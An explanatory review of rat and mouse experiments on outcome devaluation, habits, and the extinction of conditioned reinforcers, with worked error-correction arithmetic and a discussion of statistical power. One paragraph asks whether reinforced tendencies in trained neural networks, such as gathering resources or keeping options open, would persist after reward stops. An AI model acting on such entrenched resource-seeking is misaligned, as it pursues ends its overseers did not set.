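# Habits That Ignore Devalued Outcomes, and the Fading of Conditioned Reinforcers

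## Learned behaviour after its reward is gone

Animals learn to repeat behaviour that brings them food. Psychologists have long studied what happens to that behaviour when the food stops coming or the animal stops wanting it. Much of the evidence comes from rats pressing levers in small experimental chambers.

The first rat has learned that a light comes on shortly before food. An experimenter then gives it a lever that only switches on the light. The rat presses the lever repeatedly at first, but gradually presses less as the light keeps coming on without food.

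A rat spends many sessions pressing a lever for sucrose. The experimenter then gives it sucrose away from the lever, followed by an injection that makes it ill, and repeats this until the rat refuses sucrose. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses about as often as a rat that still likes sucrose.

Experimenters have found that an acquired preference for a light fades and that a well-practised routine persists. But they used different procedures and measured different things in the two cases, so the results don't show that routines are more durable than acquired preferences.

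### Working for food and working for a light

Lever pressing is an instrumental behaviour, one that an animal learns because of what it produces. What the behaviour produced in training is called its outcome, which for the second rat was sucrose. The first rat's early training was Pavlovian conditioning, in which the light came on and food followed no matter what the rat did.

After that training, the light was a conditioned reinforcer, a once neutral stimulus that can reward behaviour because it has been paired with something already rewarding. The standard way to show this is to give the animal a new action to perform. *The amygdala* (Fernando, Murray and Milton, 2013), a review of that brain structure's part in motivation, describes a procedure with two levers, one of which produces the stimulus while the other produces nothing. The levers have to be new because a rat that had earned food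 with one of them might press it because of that experience, and the pressing would not show how strongly the light reinforces behaviour.

Rats will also press a lever a little just to make something happen, so a stricter comparison has both levers produce a cue. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, one lever produced two seconds of a cue that had come before a reward, and the other produced two seconds of a cue that had not. The rats pressed more for the cue that had come before a reward. Since both levers produced a cue, the difference must come from what had followed each cue in training.

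In extinction, the outcome no longer arrives and responding usually declines. Experimenters can withhold food either when a rat presses a lever or when it sees a light. Weber, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used the lever procedure in *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*. They trained eleven rats over four days to press for two food pellets, which arrived together with a four-second light. In the six daily sessions that followed, pressing produced neither pellets nor light, and by the last session the rats pressed far less than at the end of training.

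The next day, pressing turned on the light again, still without food, and the rats pressed more. This suggests the light had kept some power to reward, although the session began with one free presentation of the light, which may have prompted some of the presses. The result doesn't show whether a light loses that power when food stops following it, because the light was absent throughout extinction and the rats could not have learned that it no longer came with food. Other experiments, which present the stimulus repeatedly on its own, find that conditioned reinforcers can lose their power.

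### Changing what the outcome is worth

Devaluation makes an outcome unwanted without changing its delivery. Experimenters do this in two main ways. They pair the food with illness, usually by injecting lithium chloride, as with the second rat, or they let the animal eat its fill of the food just before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had worked for one flavour of a nutritional drink got 45 minutes of free access to that flavour before one test and to a different flavour before another. They drank similar amounts both times, so fullness alone could not explain a difference in pressing between the tests.

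The food has to be devalued separately from the behaviour that earned it. If the rat fell ill just after pressing the lever, it might come to avoid the lever, and the experimenter could not tell whether it disliked the lever or the sucrose.

In the devaluation test, the animal can perform the behaviour again, but the behaviour produces no outcome. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) uses an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981 as its model case. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other type free. With the lever removed, the experimenters made one type of pellet sickening, until the rats would no longer eat it. They then returned the lever but gave no pellets.

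Rats that had come to dislike the pellet they earned by pressing a lever pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the pellet they had received free. Both groups had been ill and disliked a pellet they knew from the chamber, so they differed only in whether pressing had produced that pellet. The rats that pressed less must have learned during training which pellet came from pressing, and their pressing must have depended on still wanting it.

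A goal-directed action becomes less frequent when its outcome is devalued, because it depends on the outcome's present worth. The 1981 rat study is an example. Perez and Dickinson describe such an action as depending on a belief that it causes the outcome and a desire for the outcome. Devaluation removes the desire but leaves the belief in place.

A habit is behaviour that does not decrease in the devaluation test even though the animal rejects the outcome. The second rat's pressing is a habit. Bouton (2021) sets out the usual account in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of work from his laboratory. In this account, the animal has linked the response to the surrounding situation, so the situation evokes the response without any thought of the food. The classic way to produce a habit is overtraining, which means continuing to train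 well after the animal has learned the behaviour, but this does not always work.

This definition of habit is narrower than the everyday one. A rat may press a lever quickly, every day and in the same way, and its pressing may still be goal-directed. Observation alone can't show whether the pressing is habitual, because goal-directed and habitual rats behave alike as long as they value the food.

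The definition also rests on finding no difference between groups, so the test depends heavily on the comparison group. In the design that Bouton describes, both groups get the food and the lithium chloride. One group gets them together, and the other gets them on separate days and so forms no aversion. Equal pressing in the two groups is taken as evidence of a habit, but it could also mean that the devaluation failed, which the experimenter has to rule out.

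### Why the test withholds the food

If pressing still brought the sucrose during the test, a goal-directed rat and a habitual rat could produce much the same record over a whole session. The goal-directed rat would press little from the start, drawing on what it learned in the original training. The habitual rat would press, receive the sucrose, find it disgusting, and give up after a few more presses, having learned only during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty.

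Withholding the sucrose prevents that new learning. Perez and Dickinson point out that any effect of devaluation must then come from what the animal learned in training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of research on people and other animals, gives the same reason for testing without the reinforcer.

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) recounts an experiment by Balleine in which the two kinds of test gave very different results. Balleine trained hungry rats to press for food, then let one group eat until full and kept the other hungry. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones when pressing brought no food, but stopped after a few trials when it did.

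Rigoli offers another explanation for the equal pressing, which on its own looks like a habit. These rats had only ever eaten this food while hungry, so they had never learned that it is worth little on a full stomach. They may well have been pressing to get the food, based on an outdated value. Once they had eaten some of it while full, they corrected the value and stopped pressing. This is why the definition of a habit includes the words "although the animal rejects the outcome". Persistence counts as a habit only if the animal has already had the chance to learn what the outcome is now worth, as the second rat had when it turned away from sucrose.

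Experimenters often run a reacquisition test later, in which the behaviour again produces the devalued outcome. If the sucrose no longer keeps the rat pressing, the devaluation worked, so a weak aversion cannot explain why the rat pressed so much in the earlier test.

Because a devaluation test provides no food, it is also an extinction session, and pressing tends to decline as it goes on, regardless of how much the animal values the food. The comparison group also presses without food, so the difference between the groups reflects only the change in the food's value. Still, the procedure shows how easily one experiment can combine two changes, the removal of the food and the drop in its value.

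### What changed, and what the experimenter measured

An experimenter can change either whether the outcome arrives or what it is worth, and can measure either an instrumental behaviour or a stimulus's power to reward. These choices give four kinds of experiment.

| | Measure: the instrumental behaviour | Measure: a stimulus's power to reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Change: the outcome stops arriving** | Pressing for food usually declines. | The stimulus loses power as it keeps appearing without food. *The first rat, working for a light.* |
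| **Change: the outcome loses its worth** | Pressing falls if it is goal-directed and continues if it is a habit. *The second rat, trained on sucrose.* | The stimulus can still reward pressing. |

Both rats press levers, but the pressing has a different role in each case. The first rat's pressing measures what the light is worth. Each press still produces the light, but food no longer follows the light. With the second rat, the experimenter is studying the pressing itself, which produces nothing during the test.

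The rats are therefore in opposite corners of the table, and they differ both in what they learned and in what happened to the food. The light may have lost its value while the pressing lasted because learned values are more fragile than habits, or because going without food undoes any kind of learning more thoroughly than spoiling the food does. We need results from the other two corners to begin to separate these explanations.

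Weber and colleagues ran extinction sessions in which rats' pressing collapsed within six days of the food's removal, so learned behaviour does not always persist without its reward. However, the rats had only four days of training, and nobody tested whether their pressing was a habit, so the result cannot show how a habit would respond to the same treatment.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, paired a cue with sugar solution and then paired the solution with illness. Afterwards they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue. The rats pressed it even though they no longer wanted sugar, which they should not have done if they valued the cue only as a sign that sugar was coming. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become rewarding in its own right.

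That result rules out the simplest contrast between the two rats. A conditioned reinforcer, which faded for the first rat, can outlast the devaluation of the food that created it, much as the second rat's pressing did. Some of the difference between the rats may therefore come from the procedures, because the first rat repeatedly met the light without food, while the second had its sucrose devalued somewhere else. Experiments that hold one procedure fixed are needed to measure how much of the difference remains.

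The contrast has drawn interest outside animal psychology because developers train many artificial neural networks by a loosely similar process. The network acts, a scoring procedure assigns a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Training on many different tasks may reinforce broad heuristics, learned tendencies such as gathering resources or keeping options open that earned reward in most of those tasks. Researchers ask whether such a tendency would fade once reward stopped supporting it. It might fade, as the light's power to reinforce did, or it might persist, like the rat's pressing for sucrose it would refuse. It is not known which case is the better model for an entrenched heuristic, or whether either is a good one.

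## How conditioned reinforcers lose value, and when they keep it

Rats gradually stop working for a light that keeps appearing without food. But they will work for a cue that used to come before sugar, even after an experimenter has put them off the sugar. Both findings depend on how experimenters measure how hard an animal works for a stimulus.

### Learning a new response for a cue

The usual measure is the new-response test, in which a response the animal has never made before, such as pressing a lever or pulling a chain, produces the stimulus but no food. Many experimenters also take the food cup out of the chamber so that a rat cannot press and then check for a pellet. *Preconditioned cues have no value* reports a test without the food cup, in which a press produced the cue for two seconds instead of the ten it had lasted in training.

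*Function matters*, a review of research on training animals with clickers, describes another test for conditioned reinforcement. Animals learn to respond for food, and then the food stops. The response still produces the stimulus for some animals but produces nothing for the others. If the first group keeps responding for longer, the difference is attributed to reinforcement by the stimulus. But those animals might persist only because a lever that still clicks is more like the lever that used to bring food.

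Training a new response avoids this problem only if the response is unlike any the animal has already learned. *Function matters* found just one experiment that had tried to train a new behaviour with a clicker alone. The animals in it had already learned to press a lever, and the new behaviour, pressing a flap, took much the same movement.

The effect is reliable when the response is new. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, more than 1,500 rats learned that a lever signalled food, and could then poke their noses into a port to make the lever appear. They poked that port far more than one that did nothing. Rats that had approached the lever during training worked harder for it than rats that had gone to where the food arrived. The same pairing of cue and food can therefore make the cue a much stronger reinforcer for one animal than for another.

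### How the power fades

Rigoli, citing Wike's work on the older experiments, reports that a conditioned reinforcer gradually stops motivating choice when an animal keeps meeting it without food. Rescorla and Wagner's error-correction rule, which they devised for Pavlovian conditioning, gives a simple account of how this could happen. Let V be the value the animal has learned for the cue, r the reward that follows the cue on this occasion, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each presentation of the cue, the value changes like this:

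V ← V + α(r − V)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected. In training the food always comes, so r is 1 and V rises towards 1. When the food stops, r drops to 0, and each presentation removes the same fraction of the remaining value.

Suppose V starts at 1 and α is 0.2. V falls to 0.8 after one presentation without food, 0.64 after two, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. It halves about every three presentations and never reaches zero. These numbers depend heavily on α, which is 0.2 here only to keep the arithmetic easy. If α were 0.05, V would still be 0.60 after ten presentations.

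The rule also applies when food follows the cue only some of the time. V then fluctuates around the average reward, which is 0.5 if food follows half the presentations and 0.33 if it follows a third.

Williams and Dunn tested partial pairing of this kind with rats and pigeons in experiments published in 1991. The animals chose between two options, and the experimenters repeatedly switched which one was correct. In one condition, half of the correct choices produced a one-second tone and food, and the other half produced nothing. In another condition, the correct choices that didn't produce food still produced the tone. With these added tones, the animals learned each switch with far fewer errors and much less food.

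The tone had no consistent effect when food never came with it. When food came with a third of the tones rather than half, the tone became a poorer substitute for food. This fits the idea that a cue's value roughly matches how often food has recently come with it, although the experiment measured how quickly animals learned a choice and did not track a cue's value through its full decline.

In the new-response test, the cue is presented without food, so if the rule is right, it should become less rewarding while the animal is still learning to press for it. Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, saw no such decline. They gave rats two responses, one producing a cue that had come before food and the other producing a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions without food, rats with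 intact brains developed a stronger preference for the food cue.

The rats were probably still learning which response produced which cue, and this would have increased their preference even if the food cue was losing value. The cue also lasted one second in the test, compared with thirty in training, so the rats may have learned little about the missing food from each presentation. Either way, the number of presses in the first few sessions is a poor measure of V, because a rat may press more from one day to the next even as the light loses value.

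### Spoiling the food

In the error-correction rule, a cue's value, V, changes only when the cue appears. If an experimenter gives a rat sugar and then makes the rat ill, with the cue off throughout, V stays the same. V is a cached value, a stored estimate of how good something has been, without a record of which outcome made it good.

A rat might instead work for the cue because it reminds the rat of sugar, which the rat wants. In that case, making the sugar repulsive should end the rat's interest in the cue.

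The experiment by Parkinson and colleagues separates these possibilities, because their rats learned to press a lever for a cue after illness had put them off the sugar that used to follow the cue. Habit cannot explain the pressing, since the rats had never pressed the lever while they still liked sugar. The cue itself must have kept its value.

Burke and colleagues got the same result with flavoured pellets and a control for the illness. They trained 11 rats with a cue that came before the pellets, then let some of them eat the pellets for ten minutes and injected them with lithium chloride straight afterwards. They repeated this until those rats refused the pellets, which took two or three sessions. The other rats were injected on the same days but ate the pellets on different days, and kept their appetite for them.

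Both groups then worked more for the food cue than for the control cue, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Devaluation had no detectable effect on how much they worked. With so few rats, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the cue still seems to have worked as a reinforcer after devaluation. In a further experiment, rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain, showed no preference for the food cue, whether or not the food had been devalued.

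The rats in these experiments may have valued the cue for more than one reason. The cue could make a rat feel that something good was coming, without bringing any particular food to mind. It could also make the rat expect banana pellets in particular. Burke and colleagues tested whether the second kind of learning could support pressing without the first.

The experimenters began with two flavours of pellet that rats liked equally, such as banana and grape. One light came before banana pellets and another before grape. The experimenters then added a sound to each light. The banana light came on with a noise and was still followed by banana pellets. The grape light came on with a tone and was now followed by banana pellets too.

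Animals learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts what is coming, an effect called blocking. The banana light already predicted banana pellets, so the rats had nothing left to learn from the noise. The grape light predicted equally good pellets of a different flavour, so the rats could learn from the tone that banana was coming, but not how good it would be.

The error-correction rule does not predict this difference. When two cues appear together, the full version of the rule compares the reward with their combined value. Each light already had a value of 1 and the pellets were still worth 1, so the prediction error was 0 in both cases, and neither sound should have gained any value. But the five rats in this experiment worked significantly more for the tone than for the noise, and about as much for the tone as for a light with ordinary training.

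In a companion experiment, Burke and colleagues devalued the pellet that the tone predicted, and rats stopped working for the tone altogether. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also stopped rats from working for this kind of tone, but they still worked normally for an ordinary cue.

Devaluing a food can abolish conditioned reinforcement when the cue only makes a rat expect that particular food. An ordinary cue also has a general value, which seems to be enough to keep a rat working for the cue when it no longer wants the food.

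Devaluing an outcome can weaken one response to a cue while leaving another unchanged. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, a cue signalled sucrose, and rats responded either by approaching the cue or by going to the place where the sucrose would arrive. After the experimenters paired sucrose with illness, the rats went less often to the place where it arrived but approached the cue as much as before. Whether the cue appears to have kept its effect can therefore depend on which behaviour an experimenter measures.

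### A stimulus further from the food

A stimulus can also gain value without coming directly before food. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light comes before food. It then hears a tone before the light, with no food on those trials, and begins to respond to the tone too.

Rigoli describes an experiment in which Rescorla trained animals this way and then devalued the food. The animals stopped responding to the light, which had come directly before the food, but kept responding to the tone. Burke and colleagues cite Holland and Rescorla (1975) for the same general point, that devaluing food leaves second-order responding intact.

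The explanation may lie in what the animals could learn. They could connect the light with a particular food, so they could revise their response to the light when that food lost its value. No food was present when they learned about the tone. The tone came before something that food had already made attractive, and it seems to have gained some of that attractiveness without becoming linked to the food itself.

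The error-correction rule can describe this if the value of the light takes the place of r:

V(tone) ← V(tone) + α(V(light) − V(tone))

The light appears without food on these trials, so it loses value while the tone gains it. If the light starts at 1, the tone at 0 and α is 0.2, the tone's value rises to about 0.41 after four or five pairings and then begins to fall. After ten pairings, the tone has a value of 0.27 and the light 0.11. The tone's value is higher because each stimulus's value changes only when that stimulus appears, and the tone's has been moving towards the light's earlier, higher values.

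In experiments with fear, Rizley and Rescorla paired one stimulus with electric shock and then paired a second stimulus with the first. They then presented the first stimulus without shock until animals stopped responding to it. The animals still responded to the second stimulus, according to Rigoli, so it had kept the value it gained from the first even after the first lost its own.

These experiments measured how animals reacted to the stimuli, not whether they would learn a new response to produce them. Rigoli points out that nobody has yet used the new-response test to see whether a second-order cue still works as a reinforcer after its food is devalued. Rats will work for such a cue while the food still has its value. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, 15 rats worked for a second-order cue about as much as for the cue that had come directly before sucrose.

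Repeatedly presenting a conditioned reinforcer without the outcome that gave it value gradually reduces that value. Devaluing the outcome separately reduces only the part of the value that depends on expecting that particular outcome, and the value of a stimulus further removed from the outcome may not depend on that expectation at all. A conditioned reinforcer that keeps its value after devaluation may therefore still lose it when repeatedly presented alone.

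Rigoli also raises the possibility that the amount of training matters. Experiments with rats suggest that instrumental behaviour can become resistant to devaluation after long training. Conditioned reinforcement might follow the same pattern, though nobody has tested this. If it does, a cue with only a little training might stop working as a reinforcer when the food paired with it is devalued.

### An end in itself, or a signpost

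Rigoli concludes from the work of Parkinson and colleagues that a conditioned reinforcer can become something an animal seeks for its own sake. Rigoli thinks evolution may have favoured this because planning every action through to food is hard, and an animal that seeks what has usually led to food can skip much of that planning. Some reinforcement-learning programs similarly simplify their tasks by pursuing subgoals.

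*Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (Shahan, 2010) explores a rival account in which the stimulus is a signpost, or a means to an end, that guides an animal towards food without strengthening the behaviour that produced the stimulus. Part of the argument concerns resistance to change, which is how well behaviour persists when disrupted. If conditioned reinforcers strengthened behaviour as food supposedly does, altering them should alter this resistance, but the evidence Shahan reviewed suggests that it appears not to.

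Some of Shahan's own earlier results count against the signpost account. In *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006) varied how often each of two responses produced a stimulus associated with food, while keeping the rate of food the same. The animals' choices followed the rate of the stimulus, as they would have followed the rate of food. But the stimulus also signalled that food was available, so a supporter of the signpost account could argue that the animals were choosing the better source of information.

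Even food can signal where to find more food. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, a theoretical paper on reinforcement, discusses an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which pigeons that had just earned food in one place had to go to another place to earn more. The pigeons learned to switch, although strengthening should have made them repeat the response that had just produced food. But the arrangement rewarded switching, so the food may have strengthened switching itself. It is hard to think of a result that could not be explained this way, so the dispute over whether reinforcers strengthen responses is difficult to settle by experiment.

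The disagreement about conditioned reinforcers is easier to test, because if they act as signposts, they should work whenever an animal expects food from them. *Preconditioned cues have no value* found a case where this fails. The experimenters played 22 rats one sound followed by a second, before either was paired with food, and then paired the second sound with sucrose pellets. The rats then pressed a lever no more for the first sound than for a control sound. Yet when the experimenters later played them the first sound, the rats looked for food, so they had evidently worked out what it led to.

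The second-order cue was also paired with its partner 12 times, and only the order of training differed. Its partner was already valuable when the pairings took place, and rats did press for the cue. The deciding factor seems to be whether the stimulus came before something that was valuable at the time.

Searching for food did depend on the food's value. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, rats that had learned to dislike the pellets searched less when they heard this kind of sound, at least on the first few trials. Their response to the sound showed the expectation of food and the sensitivity to its value that the signpost account requires. Even so, such a sound was not enough to make rats press in the earlier experiment.

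Williams and Dunn's results with tones are also hard to explain with the signpost account. Animals could have learned which option was right from any tone that followed every correct choice, and this might have sped up their learning whether or not the tone had been paired with food. Yet a tone that had never been paired with food had no consistent effect.

The signpost account is plausibly compatible with Parkinson's result. A rat that dislikes one sugar solution may still be hungry, and the cue may signal food in general. That would explain why the rat kept working even if it didn't want the cue for its own sake. This explanation is similar to Burke and colleagues' idea of general value, and it is hard to distinguish the two using the illness experiments because each devalued only one food.

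"End in itself" is also a strong description of a cue that loses its value when food stops following it. Hungry rats stay interested in food even when nothing better follows it. Rigoli accepts that an ordinary cue is partly a means and partly an end, which fits the evidence better than calling it only one or the other. The rats in these experiments wanted the cue for more than the food it had signalled, but the cue still seems to need further pairings with food to keep its value.

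Skinner, the behaviourist psychologist, suggested that a stimulus paired with many different rewards, as money is, becomes especially valuable. If so, devaluing any one of those rewards should reduce the stimulus's value only slightly. Rigoli judges the experimental evidence for Skinner's idea to be modest at best, and proposes instead that a stimulus gains more value when it predicts reward in many different settings. No one has systematically tested that idea either.

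Rigoli also mentions that people tend to keep the ethical values they acquire when young, and takes this as a hint that acquired ends resist change. This is weak evidence, because these values may last through continued reward. Friends, family and institutions often go on rewarding the same values for decades.

### Whether a faded cue can recover

An animal that has stopped responding to a cue may still remember what the cue once meant. In Pavlovian conditioning, an extinguished response often comes back when the animal meets the stimulus in a different place (renewal), and sometimes after time has passed (spontaneous recovery). These effects suggest that extinction leaves much of the original learning in place and adds something new, such as the knowledge that food no longer comes here.

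Nobody knows whether the power of a conditioned reinforcer comes back in the same way. Rigoli thinks it may, but calls the question open and notes that researchers have not systematically studied the extinction of conditioned reinforcement. Weber and colleagues found that rats pressed more when a light returned, but this does not answer the question, because the light was absent during extinction and its power had no chance to fade.

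The error-correction rule does not predict recovery. Once V has fallen to 0.11, it stays at 0.11 in every chamber and on every later day until the cue appears again. An experiment could test this by presenting a food cue without food in one chamber until rats no longer worked for it, then letting them earn the cue with a new response in another chamber. If they worked for it there, the cue would have kept value that it seemed to have lost, and the worked example would describe only what the rats had learned to expect in the first chamber.

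## The experiments in which overtrained rats ignored devaluation

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that a reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. When a rat in a chamber presses a lever and food arrives, the chamber becomes a little more likely to make the rat press again. Perez and Dickinson explain that the rat in this theory keeps no information about the food once the food has strengthened the link.

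If that were a complete account of learning, all lever pressing would be habit, even in a rat with little training, and the pressing should never drop in a devaluation test.

### Why a pure stimulus-response theory failed

None of the first devaluation experiments on rats' lever pressing, including one that Adams published in 1980, found an effect, which was consistent with Thorndike's view. They all used variable-interval schedules, in which a pellet becomes available after an unpredictable delay and the next press collects it. A rat that already presses steadily therefore gains almost nothing by pressing faster.

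In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) used a variable-ratio schedule instead. Each press had the same chance of producing a pellet, so faster pressing earned more food. This time devaluation reduced pressing.

A stimulus-response theorist can't attribute the fall to illness or a general dislike of the chamber, because the control rats had learned to dislike the free pellet in the same way.

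Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice. The first time, rats received the earned and free foods on different days, so they could have linked each food with something else that differed between those days. The second time, the two foods strictly alternated within each session, and the result was the same.

The comparison would still be unfair if the control rats had a weaker aversion to their pellet, so Adams and Dickinson ran reacquisition tests afterwards. These confirmed that the two aversions were comparably strong.

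A pure stimulus-response theory can't account for the rats' knowledge of which food their pressing produced. The result shows that stimulus-response links weren't the only thing controlling these rats' behaviour, but such links might still have played a part, and might take over with more practice.

### From 100 rewarded presses to 500

Adams tested that possibility in five experiments published in 1982. Rats pressed a lever for sucrose, and Adams then paired the sucrose with illness. Steinfeld (2019) describes the main comparison in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, a thesis from Bouton's laboratory. Devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but had no effect on rats that had made 500.

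According to Perez and Dickinson, Adams was the first to report this change with training, and found it on several kinds of ratio schedule. Ratio schedules had produced goal-directed pressing in 1981, so an interval schedule cannot explain why devaluation had no effect in the heavily trained rats.

This result is odd if learning about consequences simply accumulates. The heavily trained rats had received sucrose after a press five times as often, so they had more opportunity to learn what pressing produced, yet their pressing depended less on whether they still wanted the sucrose. Adams suggested that extended training makes behaviour autonomous, meaning that it no longer depends on the outcome's value.

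Extended training also gives rats more experience with the food. A rat with 500 rewarded presses has eaten many more pellets without becoming ill, and animals generally form weaker aversions to familiar foods. It has also eaten the pellets while hungry more often, which may make their old value harder to revise. The same number of injections may therefore produce a weaker aversion in the heavily trained rats, so the experimenter has to show that they reject the food as firmly as the others.

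Other researchers have found the same loss of sensitivity. Perez and Dickinson include Holland's 2004 experiments among several independent replications. Thrailkill and Bouton (2015) found this loss in free-operant experiments, in which rats can press whenever they like during a long session. According to Bouton, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit in this procedure.

Steinfeld describes one of these experiments, in which Thrailkill and Bouton gave rats either moderate or extensive training, then devalued the food for half the rats in each group. They tested all the rats without food, both in the training chamber and in a familiar chamber where the rats had never pressed a lever. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the moderately trained rats, by about the same amount in each chamber.

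The number of rewarded presses needed to turn an action into a habit depends heavily on the procedure, so neither 360 nor 500 is a general threshold. Rats in Bouton's laboratory were still sensitive to devaluation after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses when food was available only during short tones. In some procedures, habits may not form at all.

Even the moderately trained rats in the 2015 experiments did not stop pressing altogether. Thrailkill and Bouton suggest that devaluation had removed the goal-directed part of their behaviour and exposed a habit that was already forming. Steinfeld writes that the remaining pressing must be habitual, but that is too strong, because rats press levers a little just to make something happen, and a hungry rat may press in the hope of a different food. Some of the remaining pressing was probably habit, but the devaluation test can't measure how much.

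### Checking that the food has lost its value

An experiment by Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, shows how the standard checks work together. They trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals, each signal combining sound and light. During one signal only the left lever could produce sucrose pellets, and during the other only the right lever could. The main training lasted just six sessions, too few to count as overtraining. But every signal gave the rats a chance to earn food, and habits seem to form more easily when a signal reliably leads to reward.

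Turner and Balleine then offered the rats sucrose pellets for half an hour, away from the levers. Immediately afterwards, they injected ten rats with lithium chloride and ten with a harmless salt solution. By the third day the lithium group was eating far fewer pellets, which is direct evidence that they had come to reject the food.

In the devaluation test, the two groups pressed at similar rates. The experimenters then gave a second test in which pressing produced pellets again. The lithium group pressed less than the other group in this test and ate fewer of the pellets it earned. The difference in pressing appeared only after the first pellets arrived. So the aversion was strong enough to reduce pressing, but only when pressing produced pellets.

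The control rats in this experiment had not been ill, unlike those in the usual unpaired design. The unpaired control is essential when pressing falls, because otherwise illness alone might explain the fall. It matters less when pressing stays the same, because if illness had made the lithium rats sluggish, they would have pressed less than the controls and looked goal-directed.

Rats that have become ill from a food may need to taste it again before its lower value affects how much they press for it, like the full rats in Balleine's experiment on hunger. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The rats first worked for water, then for sucrose in a single session. Half received lithium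 chloride immediately after that session. The rest received it six hours later, which does not put rats off sucrose in this procedure.

In a test without sucrose the next day, rats that had received the immediate injection performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often. On that evidence alone, the first action looks like a habit, but these rats soon cut down on both actions when the experimenters brought back the sucrose.

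A second experiment helps explain the difference. This time all the rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose session. Some then tasted sucrose again before the test, while others tasted only water. The rats that had tasted sucrose again performed the first action less, but the extra taste did not affect the second action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action further from the food changes only after the animal has experienced the food's new value, while an action close to the food can change without that experience.

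Rescorla had found that a single pairing with illness reduced lever pressing and chain pulling even when rats did not taste the food again. Balleine and colleagues point to a difference in the equipment. Rats in their earlier experiments had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, while Rescorla's rats had no panel. Pressing was therefore closer to eating in Rescorla's experiments. This explanation fits the results, but it means an experimenter can't assume one pairing is enough.

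The usual procedure avoids most of this problem by pairing the food with illness several times. At the second pairing, the rat tastes a food that has already made it ill, which gives it a chance to learn the food's new value. By continuing until the rat refuses the pellets, the experimenter also checks that it has learned this value.

Measuring several behaviours in the same animal is another useful check. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice learned to press two levers for two different rewards, and the experimenters devalued one reward. After prolonged training, devaluation no longer reduced lever pressing, but it still reduced licking. A failed devaluation would have left both behaviours unchanged, so it can't easily explain why only the pressing persisted.

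### What persistent pressing implies

When an animal passes these checks and still presses as much as the controls, researchers usually infer, as in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, that the outcome's current value does not motivate its pressing.

A habit that one change does not affect can still respond strongly to another. The lithium rats in Turner and Balleine's experiment pressed less when the pellets returned. Thrailkill and Bouton's heavily trained rats also pressed less in the second chamber, even though devaluation had not affected them. None of these experiments supports using "habit" to mean behaviour that an animal cannot stop, as people sometimes do.

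The experiments also don't rule out other kinds of value. A rat could have a cached value for pressing, which would stay high if the experimenter devalued the food away from the lever. The lever might also have become attractive through its association with food, much as the cue did in Parkinson's experiment. In either case, the rat would be pressing because of something it valued, but the pressing would still count as a habit under the devaluation test.

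A rat that ignores devaluation may still remember the food. A cue that has signalled a particular food makes rats press more on the lever that earned that food. Colwill and Rescorla, and later Holland, found that the cue still has this effect after rats have learned to reject the food. The cue seems to influence the choice of lever by bringing the specific food to mind, even though the rat no longer wants it. A devaluation test measures only whether the food's current value affects pressing, not whether the rat remembers the food.

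### The weakness of a null result

The evidence for a habit is the lack of a difference between groups, so anything else that hides a difference can be mistaken for a habit. Turner and Balleine warn that an animal might be insensitive to devaluation because it is confused or because something has impaired its goal-directed control. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, make the related criticism that inferring a habit from insensitivity is controversial because the field has no positive definition of a habit.

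Small experiments make the problem worse. With ten rats in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 0.94 standard deviations either side of the observed difference. Even if the two groups pressed at the same average rate, the data would be compatible with a true reduction of almost one standard deviation, which psychologists normally call a large effect.

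With ten rats per group and a 5% significance level, the usual statistical test would detect a true difference of one standard deviation only about 56% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 17 rats per group, and detecting a difference of half a standard deviation that often takes about 64. Few laboratories test that many rats, so at best a single experiment can usually rule out only a large effect of devaluation.

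To show that training turns actions into habits, an experimenter also has to test whether devaluation reduces pressing by a different amount after 100 rewarded presses than after 500. Finding a significant reduction after 100 presses but not after 500 isn't enough, because the two reductions could be nearly the same size, with one just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside it. The difference between the reductions is noisier than the effect of devaluation at one level of training, so estimating it as precisely takes twice as many rats per group.

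Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained separate groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, then devalued the food by letting rats eat it for an hour before a three-minute test. Devaluation reduced pressing after 8 days of training, but not after 2 or 16. This pattern is hard to reconcile with treating every null result as a habit.

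The null result at 16 days looks like the effect of overtraining, but that can't explain the same result at 2 days, because those rats had barely begun training. Iguchi et al. propose that a different learning process operates at the start of training, before rats have worked out exactly what each action does. The groups were also so small that an effect could have been missed by chance.

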